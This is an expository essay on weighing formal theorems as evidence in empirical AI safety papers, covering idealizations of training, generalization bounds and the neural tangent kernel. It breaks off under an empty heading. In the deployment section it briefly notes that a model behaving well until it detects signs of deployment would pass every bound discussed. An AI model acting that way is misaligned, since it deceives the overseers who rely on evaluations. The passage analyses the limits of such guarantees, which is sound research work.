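# How much evidential weight formal theorems should carry in empirical AI safety papers

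## What a theorem can and cannot add to an empirical paper

Empirical AI safety papers report how particular models behaved when researchers trained or prompted them. Many of these papers also contain a theorem, usually to support a broader claim, for instance that the same thing must happen in any model trained the same way. But the proof nearly always concerns a simplified version of training, so readers have to judge the theorem's evidential weight, meaning how much it should change the probability they assign to a claim about real systems.

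### Training in outline

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly finding the direction in which a small change to the parameters reduces it fastest and taking a step in that direction. The length of the step depends on a setting called the step size or learning rate.

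A language model is also a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible output in each situation. Developers commonly adjust that policy through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developers then train the policy to score well under the reward model. The score is only a proxy for human preferences, as *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) points out, and a policy that chases it too hard can drift into text that scores highly and reads badly. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is the KL divergence, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as

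$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the starting policy $Q$ gives two replies equal probability and the trained policy $P$ gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms).

### What a proof establishes

A theorem has the form "if A, then C". Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss gives a small example. If the loss is $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$, where $a$ is the curvature of the bowl, a step of size $\eta$ moves $x$ to $x - \eta a x = (1 - \eta a)x$. If $a$ is below $2/\eta$, the factor $1 - \eta a$ lies between −1 and 1, so the distance from the bottom shrinks toward zero. If $a$ is above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with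 a bowl whose steepest curvature is 20. At step size 0.09 the factor in that direction is −0.8 and gradient descent converges; at 0.11 it is −1.2 and gradient descent diverges.

The argument is valid, but it is only about bowls, so rechecking the algebra can't show whether a neural network's loss has that shape. To find out, someone has to train a network and look. In one run with step size 0.01, Cohen and colleagues tracked the steepest curvature of the loss at the network's current parameters. This curvature rose until it crossed the threshold of 200. The parameters then began to oscillate with growing swings, much as the theorem about bowls predicts. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. It then went back to falling, unevenly, whereas on a true bowl it would have grown without limit. The theorem remained true throughout the run, but the bowl was a good description of the network's loss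 for only part of it.

### Four links from proof to claim

For a theorem to support a claim about a real system, four things have to be in order:

1. The proof is valid.
2. The formal statement says what the paper's prose says.
3. The assumptions hold of the real system, or nearly hold.
4. The conclusion survives when the assumptions hold only nearly.

Proofs sometimes contain errors. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) notes that the paper introducing Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, included a convergence theorem whose proof later turned out to be wrong. Software can now remove most of this risk. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) verified the two main theorems of *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step of a proof written as code.

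Lean cannot check the English around the theorem. For example, Furman and colleagues verified a result about local minima, points where no small change to the parameters lowers the loss. It applies to tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks, when the network can represent the target exactly. In that setting, every local minimum that also has minimum norm (roughly, no needlessly large parameters) is the best possible solution. The paper states these conditions openly, but a reader who remembers only that "deep networks have no bad local minima" is remembering a different claim, which Lean did not verify. Words with both a technical and a looser meaning can cause the same confusion. Lipton and Steinhardt's example is "generalization", which technically means doing well on fresh examples of the same kind but is also used to mean carrying over from the laboratory to the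 world. They also criticize theorems that lend authority to a paper without supporting its main claims, a form of "mathiness". The empirical paper *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) avoids this problem by labeling its three predictions for an idealized learner as motivation, not as theorems about network training.

The third link almost never holds exactly. An assumption known to be false of the real system, made so that something can be proved, is an idealization. Idealizations are common in the sciences, and they are useful when they are close enough to the truth for the purpose. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, therefore ask whether a model is "adequate" rather than correct. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but hopeless for calculating electron orbitals. An idealization about a network likewise has to be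 judged separately for each conclusion drawn from it, because it may be adequate for one and inadequate for another.

The fourth link goes back to the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem. Fletcher (2020) recounts in *The Principle of Stability* that Duhem considered a deduction from exact premises useless to a physicist until someone also proves that the conclusion stays approximately true when the premises are only approximately true. Fletcher's simplest illustration is a falling particle. If the model's starting speed is wrong by one millimeter per second, the predicted position is off by a centimeter after ten seconds and 86 meters after a day, and the error keeps growing. A small enough initial error keeps the prediction as accurate as anyone likes for any fixed period, but no error in speed, however small, does so for all time. The model's conclusions about position can therefore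 carry over to the real particle only if they cover a limited period.

Links 3 and 4 together are the bridging premise, the unproved claim that the real system satisfies the theorem's assumptions closely enough for the conclusion to apply to it.

### The usual idealizations

One common idealization in machine learning theory is the perfect optimizer. The theorem describes the policy or network with the best possible score, but training produces only what gradient descent reaches, and the two can differ enormously. Parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of a bit string is odd or even, are an example. Furman and colleagues note that a modest network can compute any of these functions exactly, yet gradient descent cannot learn them efficiently. A theorem about "the network that minimizes the loss" would therefore describe a solution that training would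 not find in any reasonable time.

As the step size shrinks to zero, gradient descent becomes a smooth curve called gradient flow, which is far easier to analyze. But the two can behave differently. On the bowl with curvature 20, gradient flow always converges to the bottom, while gradient descent with step size 0.11 diverges. The difference matters for networks too. When Cohen and colleagues computed every step from the whole training set, the curvature typically rose to the threshold of $2/\eta$ and hovered there. Practical training nearly always computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and then the curvature doesn't settle at any particular value, although the step size still strongly influences it. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models whole-set training at the threshold by replacing gradient flow with three coupled equations for the center, direction and size of the oscillation.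 When the oscillation is set to zero, these equations reduce to gradient flow.

Infinite data means the theorem uses the average loss over every input that could occur. A real spam filter learns from, say, ten thousand emails and may memorize them. The theorem assumes training uses the average loss over all the emails anyone might send, so this memorization cannot arise.

In theorems about infinite width, each layer of the network has infinitely many units. In the standard version of this limit each parameter barely moves during training, and the curvature of the loss stays put. Cohen and colleagues measured the curvature in a VGG, an ordinary image classifier, and saw it climb from 6.3 to a peak of 2227.6. (They also found that the climb is milder in wider networks, so the limit points in the right direction.)

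Lastly, theorists often simplify the loss by using squared error, which makes the algebra easier. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability on the right answer. When Cohen and colleagues trained the same small network with each loss, using steps small enough to avoid oscillation, the curvature kept rising to the end under squared error but dropped late in training under cross-entropy.

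Theories of RLHF add their own idealizations. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) assumes, as is typical, that every reply has a single true reward, that this reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The first assumption is doubtful when raters want different things from a reply.

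### Limit, existence and worst-case theorems

The form of a theorem often shows where its bridging premise is weakest. A limit theorem describes what happens as some quantity goes to infinity or a step size goes to zero. For example, the output of an untrained network with one hidden layer is a sum of $N$ independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a bell curve as $N$ grows. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the leading correction at finite width, which shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. A reader can use that rate to estimate how wrong the limit is for a network of a given size. Without a rate, the reader can't tell whether the limit becomes accurate at a thousand units or only at a number larger than any computer could hold.

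An existence theorem establishes that something with a given property exists. The best known in this field is the universal approximation theorem: for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some network with a single hidden layer stays within that tolerance everywhere in the region. The proof combines units into small bumps and approximates the function with them. The theorem does not specify how many units the network needs or how to find the right parameters. Welper (2024), in *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks*, observes that mathematicians pick the parameters by hand in results of this kind, so it remains unclear what training can achieve.

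Worst-case theorems concern the hardest input or opponent. One example is the difficulty of learning parity. Another, cited in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is that finding the best parameters for even a simple two-layer network is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. The book adds that optimizing neural networks is often easy in practice. Both can be true because the data that people care about need not resemble the hardest case. Such a theorem still refutes any explanation of deep learning's success that would apply equally to all targets, which is how Furman and colleagues use it.

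### How far a proof should move belief

A little probability makes the role of the bridging premise precise. Let $b$ be a reader's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the bridging premise holds. Let $p$ be the probability of C if it holds, as judged before anyone has the proof, and $q$ the probability of C if it fails. Before the proof, the reader's belief in C is

$$bp + (1-b)q.$$

The proof shows that C follows whenever the bridging premise holds, so $p$ becomes 1. It gives no information about the other case, so $q$ stays where it was, and belief becomes

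$$b + (1-b)q.$$

The gain is $b(1-p)$. Ord and colleagues use the same decomposition for risk estimates, with "the argument is sound" in place of the bridging premise.

Suppose $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.4$. If a reader gives the bridging premise only a 0.2 chance, the theorem raises their probability for C from 0.44 to 0.52. If a reader gives the premise a 0.9 chance, the theorem raises their probability for C from 0.58 to 0.94. An experiment whose result is five times as likely if C is true as if C is false (a likelihood ratio of 5) would raise the first reader's probability from 0.44 to about 0.80. The theorem affects the first reader as much as an experiment with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 would, and the second reader as much as one with a ratio of about 11.

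These figures depend on the first two links holding. A one-in-ten chance that the proof is broken would reduce the first reader's gain from 0.08 to about 0.07, much less than the difference $b$ makes. A reader will therefore usually learn more from testing the assumptions than from rechecking the algebra. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that the relevance of idealized theory to real systems is unknown until someone tests it. A theorem can make such a test strong evidence for its conclusion. Under the rule, a result that raised $b$ from 0.2 to 0.9 would raise belief in C from 0.52 to 0.94 with the theorem, but only from 0.44 to 0.58 without it.

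When C is a safety guarantee, the probability that C is false also matters. If C has a probability of 0.94, the remaining 0.06 comes entirely from the case where the bridging premise fails, so a stronger proof from the same assumptions cannot reduce it. In a more extreme example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance if it were flawed, the overall chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million.

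Because the gain is $b(1-p)$, an unsurprising theorem changes belief little even when its assumptions are realistic. If everyone already expected C in the idealized setting, with $p = 0.95$, then the gain is less than 0.05 even at $b = 0.9$. The proof may still be valuable for explaining why C holds.

The other consequence is that a reader who suspects that a theorist chose the assumptions to get the result should lower $b$. A theorist can often try one simplification after another until the desired conclusion follows, and an assumption's usefulness in the proof is no evidence that it resembles real training. Furman and colleagues raise this worry about earlier proofs that loss landscapes have no bad local minima. Several of those proofs concern deep linear networks, which can compute only linear functions and so contain no hard-to-learn targets. The assumptions may therefore have removed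 the difficulty that the theorem was meant to explain. Suppose a reader starts at $b = 0.5$, with $p$ and $q$ as before, and so believes C to degree 0.50. Taken at face value, the theorem would raise that to 0.70. If the reader sees that the theorist picked the assumptions to get the result, and cuts $b$ to 0.2, belief in C ends at 0.52.

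## Generalization bounds for neural networks

A network that gets nearly every training example right may have learned the task, or it may have memorized the answers. Its generalization gap is its error rate on new examples minus its error rate on the training examples. A generalization bound is a theorem stating that, with high probability, this gap is no larger than a given number.

Generalization bounds need fewer idealizations than most theorems about neural networks. Many hold for whatever network comes out of training, so they don't assume a perfect optimizer, infinite data or infinite width. They do assume that training examples and fresh examples are independent draws from the same source. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. In the laboratory, researchers can easily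 satisfy it by shuffling a dataset and setting part of it aside, and the usual problem with the bounds is that their conclusions are too weak.

### The simplest bound

Suppose that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and that there are $m$ training examples. Before seeing the data, someone assigns every possible model $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all the models at once satisfy

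$$\text{gap}(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln (1/P(h)) + \ln (1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the simplest generalization bounds, and the proof is short. For one model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap above $\epsilon$ to $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. Setting this expression equal to $\delta P(h)$, the failure probability allowed for model $h$, and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the limit on that model's gap. The allowed probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so the chance that any model exceeds its limit is at most $\delta$.

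Compression gives a convenient prior. If a coding scheme fixed in advance describes $h$ in $L$ bits, then $P(h)$ can be $2^{-L}$, and $\ln(1/P(h))$ is $L \ln 2$. With $m = 60{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a model that compresses to 2 million bits gets a bound of about 3.4, so its error on fresh examples is at most 340 percentage points above its training error. That is true of every model, so the bound is vacuous. A model that compresses to 10,000 bits gets a bound of about 0.24. The bound passes 1 at roughly 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes. Before compression, a network with a million parameters stored at 32 bits each takes up 32 million bits.

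A vacuous bound has no evidential weight, however realistic its assumptions, because nobody doubted that the error would be below 340%.

The same formula covers ordinary testing on held-out examples. A model fixed before anyone draws the test examples can have $P(h) = 1$, and with 10,000 test examples the bound is then 1.5 percentage points. A developer who only wants to know the error rate should therefore use a test set. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) distinguish a test set, which measures performance after the fact, from a good bound, which is a scientific theory that predicts when learning will succeed. Most of the argument over bounds has been about whether they provide such a theory.

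### Networks that fit random labels

The classical theory relied on uniform convergence. A class of models has this property if, given enough examples, training error is close to true error for every model in the class at once. The number of examples needed depends on the capacity of the class. The standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

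This theory suggested that networks generalize because training confines them to a class with low capacity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, after replacing its labels with random ones. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labeled training images and 9.78% on the test images, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fit 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

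A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must be the same for both CIFAR-10 runs. The gap with random labels was about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large for the true labels too, where the actual gap was 14 points. Explicit regularization, meaning devices added to training to discourage memorization, did not account for the difference. The network trained on true labels reached 85.75% test accuracy without any, and adding two common devices raised that only to 89.05%.

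Zhang and colleagues also proved that for any labels on $n$ inputs of dimension $d$, there exists a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters that fits them. Their experiment showed that gradient descent finds such fits in the networks people use in practice.

The experiment removed the premise used to apply the classical theorems to neural networks, which was that trained networks effectively belong to a low-capacity class. It did not refute the theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the theorems guarantee good performance for low-capacity classes on any data source. A high-capacity class has no such guarantee but may still do well on data that suit it.

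A popular replacement explanation is that gradient descent prefers the simplest of the many models that fit the training data perfectly. Part of this has been proved for linear models, where gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects a small norm, or any similar property of an individual model, to low error on new data. The classical results were about the simplicity of classes of models, so calling an individual model "simple" makes an unproved assumption look like an application of those results. The compression bound does not clearly fill this gap, because which models count as short depends on the code chosen in advance.

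### The first non-vacuous bounds

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, got below 100% with a method called PAC-Bayes. It replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution $Q$ over models, and each prediction uses parameters drawn afresh from $Q$. If $\hat{e}(Q)$ is the average training error and $e(Q)$ the average true error, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

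$$D_{KL}(\hat{e}(Q)\,\|\,e(Q)) \le \frac{D_{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(m/\delta)}{m-1}.$$

The left side compares two coins that come up heads with probabilities $\hat{e}(Q)$ and $e(Q)$. On the right, the KL divergence between $Q$ and the prior $P$ replaces the earlier code length. The method is useful when a trained network sits in a flat region, where many nearby parameter settings work about as well. $Q$ can then be broad, which makes the KL divergence smaller because the parameters don't have to be specified precisely.

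Dziugaite and Roy trained networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then optimized the center and spread of $Q$ to minimize the bound. They centered the prior on the network's random starting parameters, which is legitimate because those don't depend on the data. For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, equivalent to a code of about 7,400 bits. The bound on the error was 16.1%, and the randomized network's measured error was 3.4%. Over six architectures, the largest with 2.4 million parameters, the bounds ranged from 16% to 22%. With random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound was vacuous, as it should be.

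Unlike the capacity bounds, these bounds distinguished learning from memorizing. They also gave some support to the idea that flat regions are related to generalization, since a narrow region would have produced a vacuous bound. But the theorem covers the randomized network from the second optimization and gives no guarantee for the original network, which had a test error of 1.8%.

### Bounds that grow with the data

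Error bounds for unmodified networks stayed far above 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that two prominent bounds also rose with more training data while test error fell, so a constant factor could not explain the gap. They trained five-layer networks on different amounts of handwritten-digit data, stopping each time when the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, while the two bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. With 16 times as much data, the error shrinks by a factor of about 3.3 and the bounds grow by a factor of at least about 6.6.

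The bounds grew because they contain norms of the network's weights, and those norms increased faster than the $\sqrt{m}$ in the denominator as the amount of data grew. These networks updated their parameters after every example, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some settings no refinement of uniform convergence could give a useful bound. Their main example is a linear classifier whose inputs have a few informative coordinates and a great many noise coordinates. After one step of gradient descent, the classifier has the right weights on the informative coordinates, and its weights on the noise coordinates are a sum of the noise vectors from the training set. The noise in a new input is nearly unrelated to that sum, so the classifier is almost always right on new inputs.

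Flipping the sign of all the noise in the training set produces a dataset that was exactly as likely to be drawn, because the noise is symmetric. The classifier gets every example in this flipped dataset wrong, because the noise it stored now counts against the correct answer. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model, and each model has its own flipped dataset. The bound must therefore be at least $1-\epsilon$ even though the true error is at most $\epsilon$. This holds even if the bound covers only models that training would produce.

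The theorem proves that a counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the general claim that a sufficiently refined uniform convergence bound always explains generalization. It does not establish whether ordinary networks resemble the counterexample. Nagarajan and Kolter offered some evidence of a resemblance by training a two-layer network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified the whole set. For deep networks in general, they only conjecture that training finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small irregularities near the training points. They also leave open whether uniform convergence can explain generalization in networks trained with explicit regularization.

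If the conjecture is right, it would explain why the non-vacuous bounds apply to modified networks, since randomizing or compressing a network may remove the irregularities. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with an excellent bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem shows that uniform convergence cannot extend that bound to the original classifier.

### Ranking networks by their bounds

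The quantity inside a loose bound may still be lower for networks that generalize better, so the bound could be useful for ranking networks even if its value means little. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven training settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, across three values each, and trained networks with all 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10 to about the same training loss. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They then computed 40 measures, some from theorems and some from earlier experiments, and compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by actual generalization gap.

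A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means a reversed order. The second column below averages over comparisons in which only one setting changes.

| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms of the layers | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Depth alone, otherwise random | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
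| Sharpness, scaled to parameter size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus a little noise | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral-norm bound ranked the networks backwards. Its proof establishes only that the gap is below a certain quantity, so the gap can fall while that quantity rises. Jiang and colleagues therefore write that when a bound is vacuous, its proof is no evidence that the measure in it causes generalization. Experiments can mislead too, as the row for depth alone shows. A measure that only detects how many layers a network has would score almost as well over all networks as the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. Only the comparison in the second column distinguishes the two measures.

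Sharpness did best among these measures. It measures how small a change to the parameters can spoil the fit to the training data, and it is closely related to the flatness that Dziugaite and Roy used. So the theory had some predictive value, but finding out which theorem was predictive required an experiment.

Gastpar and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why so many bounds are loose. For example, suppose half of a large collection of images is in the training set, and a network that can represent any labeling of the collection fits that half perfectly. The true labels might all match the network's, so that its error is zero. Or the labels of the unseen half might be arbitrary, so that the network gets about half of those wrong and its overall error is about 1/4. Both cases are compatible with the same network and training set, so an estimate that depends only on those two must be off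 by at least 1/8 in one of the cases. Gastpar and colleagues show that failures of this size occur for roughly half of the combinations of learning algorithm and data source in their setting. In their second theorem, the estimate can also depend on the learning algorithm, but an algorithm that learns certain tasks well still can't have a bound that is tight for every data source.

Neither theorem rules out a bound that is tight in a particular favorable case, and Gastpar and colleagues concede that it can be reasonable not to care about tightness everywhere. They advise stating which data sources or algorithms a bound is meant for. The shared-source assumption (i.i.d. sampling) is then no longer enough, and a paper that uses the bound must defend the additional assumption about the data as it would any other bridging premise.

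### Bounds for language models

The digit classifiers had many more parameters than training examples, but a language model that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget trains on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. If each parameter takes 3 bits to store, the model has only 0.15 bits per training token, which leaves little room for memorizing the text.

Finzi and colleagues turned this into a bound. They measure loss in nats per token, where the loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Let $\hat{R}$ be the training loss, $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $C$ the complexity, roughly the number of parameters per token times the bits per parameter times $\ln 2$. Then, with high probability,

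$$\text{expected loss} \le \hat{R} + C \ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantization gap}.$$

$\Sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token, $\sqrt{2C}$ accounts for smoothing the predictions, and the quantization gap is the loss added by rounding the parameters to a few bits. In the paper's illustrative case, with 50,000 possible tokens and 3 bits per parameter, $C$ is about 1/9. The four added terms are about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, for a total of 1.8 nats.

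The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 3.8, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing. As a geometric mean, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 13% on the training text, and the theorem guarantees a little over 2%. This is much higher than the one in 50,000 from uniform guessing, but still far below what anyone measures on held-out text.

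Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it stopped working well when rounded to 4 bits. For the others, both the bound and the training loss improved with size. The two largest terms in the bound on the gap stay constant as models grow at a fixed number of bits per parameter. The bound on the gap falls because the other two terms decline, which Finzi and colleagues measured but did not prove, so "provably" in the title needs some care. They also argue that the information in a model grows more slowly than its training data, which would lower the bound on the gap further, but this relies on an empirical scaling law continuing to hold. A falling bound also does not show that the gap itself is falling.

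The guarantee is also narrower than a claim about how well language models generalize. It covers a model with rounded parameters whose predictions have been mixed with uniform guessing. At $C = 1/9$, the recommended mixture is about one-tenth uniform guessing, so about one in every ten tokens sampled from the model would be random, and nobody would deploy it. The expected loss is also averaged only over contexts in the training data, with each next token redrawn after the same preceding text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from there to whole new passages is not yet understood.

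Other recent bounds show that a bound can be "non-vacuous" while only slightly better than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with a count of active internal features. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the resulting bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. With less calibration data, the bound is 20.11, which is worse than guessing.

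*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and bounds the performance of an optimized prompt, which has a much shorter description than the weights. For a 20-token prompt drawn from a 50,000-token vocabulary, the simplest bound on the gap between training and test error is about 0.33 with 1,000 examples. With 100 examples it is 1.05, which is vacuous because the gap can't exceed 1. A prior that favors plausible prompts can tighten the bound if the optimized prompt is one of them.

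### Sensitivity to harmless changes

A measure that explains generalization should change little when a change to training doesn't affect generalization. In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) found that many measures fail this test. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on pictures of clothing, and varied the optimizer and the learning rate. On small training sets, the path norm, one such measure, was about 100,000 with one optimizer and about 0.1 with another, although test error was nearly the same. Lowering the second optimizer's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm above 100,000, again with little change in test error.

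They also proved that, for networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of their weights, two different training schedules produce the same function at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights must therefore give different values for identical predictors. Designers can build a network to satisfy the theorem's assumption, and the conclusion is about the measures themselves, so the bridging premise is unusually secure.

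A tight bound can still fail to explain why a network generalizes. Zhang and Louis examined a 2022 compression bound that was among the tightest available. Most of the bound's value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose toward the test error as the dataset grew. The complexity term, which was supposed to explain generalization, stayed almost flat. The bound was close to the test error largely because compression had raised the network's training error.

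One objection is that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer affects which network training finds. Zhang and Louis accept this when changing the optimizer changes the network's predictions, and object only to measures that change when the predictions don't. They prefer a bound based on how likely random parameters are to fit the training labels. This bound tracked the difficulty of different datasets well, but they compute it by approximating the network with an infinitely wide one. The approximation ignores how training shapes the network's internal features, which may partly explain the bound's stability.

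### When deployment differs from training

The assumption that inputs come from the same source as the training data is the easiest to satisfy in the laboratory, but the hardest to satisfy in safety applications. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which described a contest to predict generalization, gives self-driving cars as a case where coping with new environments is critical. Suppose a bound guarantees at most 1% error on the training source, and 5% of the inputs in deployment are of a kind that this source never produces. The model could fail on all of those inputs without violating the theorem, so the guarantee weakens to about 6% error overall. If a malicious user chooses all the inputs, the theorem guarantees nothing. A bound can include a term for the distance between training and deployment, but then someone has to estimate that distance for inputs that have not yet arrived.

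Even without malicious users, the text a chatbot responds to departs from its training source, because it includes the chatbot's own earlier output. Developers also change the model after pretraining, and researchers have begun to study bounds for that stage. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concerns training in which a model earns reward for answers that can be checked. A bound for that stage would still apply only to new tasks from the training source.

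These bounds also cover only average error, which can hide complete failure on rare inputs. If a filter misses every request in a dangerous category that makes up one request in 10,000, its average error rises by a hundredth of a percentage point. Even the bound from 10,000 held-out examples, at 1.5 points, is much too coarse to reveal this failure. Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier has almost no error on average but fails completely on a set that anyone who knew the training data could construct. A model that behaved well until it saw some sign of deployment absent from its training data would likewise satisfy every bound described here.

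A bound's relevance to safety also depends on which loss it covers. Finzi and colleagues bound how well a model predicts natural text, and they note that the quality of the text it generates may be more relevant. A model can have a low prediction loss and still give harmful answers, since natural text contains many of them. A bound on the error of a classifier that detects harmful requests would be more relevant to safety. It could justify some confidence that the classifier had not merely memorized its training examples, as long as new requests came from the same source as those examples.

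## The neural tangent kernel and infinitely wide networks

A generalization bound applies to the trained network and doesn't describe how training produced it. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved a theorem that describes the whole training process for infinitely wide networks. As a network's layers widen without limit, training becomes kernel regression, an older method that mathematicians understand well. For a few years, many theorists hoped this limit would explain deep learning.

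### From gradient descent to a kernel

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$. Close to the starting parameters $\theta_0$, the output is nearly a linear function of the parameters:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how fast the output on $x$ changes with each parameter. The right-hand side is the linearized network, which is linear in the parameters but can still be a complicated function of $x$.

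Now train the original network with squared error on examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$. Gradient flow moves the parameters in the direction $\sum_j (y_j - f(x_j))\nabla_\theta f(x_j)$. By the chain rule, the output on any input $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = \sum_{j=1}^n K(x,x_j)\,(y_j - f(x_j)), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how strongly a correction to the output on $x'$ also moves the output on $x$.

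This equation is exact for any network under gradient flow, whatever its width. It is hard to solve because the gradients change as the parameters move, so $K$ changes too. If $K$ stayed fixed, the equation would be linear. For a network whose output starts at zero, training would then end at

$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} K(x,x_i)\,(H^{-1})_{ij}\,y_j,$$

where $H$ is the table of kernel values between training examples. This is kernel regression. With a single training example the formula reduces to $y_1 K(x,x_1)/K(x_1,x_1)$. If the label is 1, $K(x_1,x_1)=2$ and $K(x,x_1)=1.2$, the output on $x$ is 0.6.

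### Why the kernel stays fixed

The two-layer network in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) shows the reason most simply. It has $m$ hidden units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m a_r \max(w_r\cdot x,\,0).$$

Each $a_r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and stays fixed, and the weights $w_r$ start at random values of size about 1.

Suppose $m$ is 10,000 and training has to change the output by about 1. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ is then 0.01. If every unit's weights move by 0.01 in the right direction, each unit changes the output by 0.0001, and together they change it by 1. The weights of each unit need to move less in a wider network. With a million units, 0.001 would be enough.

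For inputs of length 1, the kernel of this network is $x\cdot x'$ times the fraction of units that are active (above zero) on both inputs. This fraction is random at the start, but it is close to its expected value when the number of units $m$ is large. Training can change it only by switching units on or off, and moving each unit's weights by 0.01 switches only units that were already very near the threshold, roughly one in a hundred. Du and colleagues proved that the random deviation from the limiting kernel at the start and the change during training both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$.

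Jacot and colleagues proved the corresponding result for deep networks with smooth activation functions. Their proof covers any fixed training time and takes the layers to infinite width one after another.

### What the theorems established

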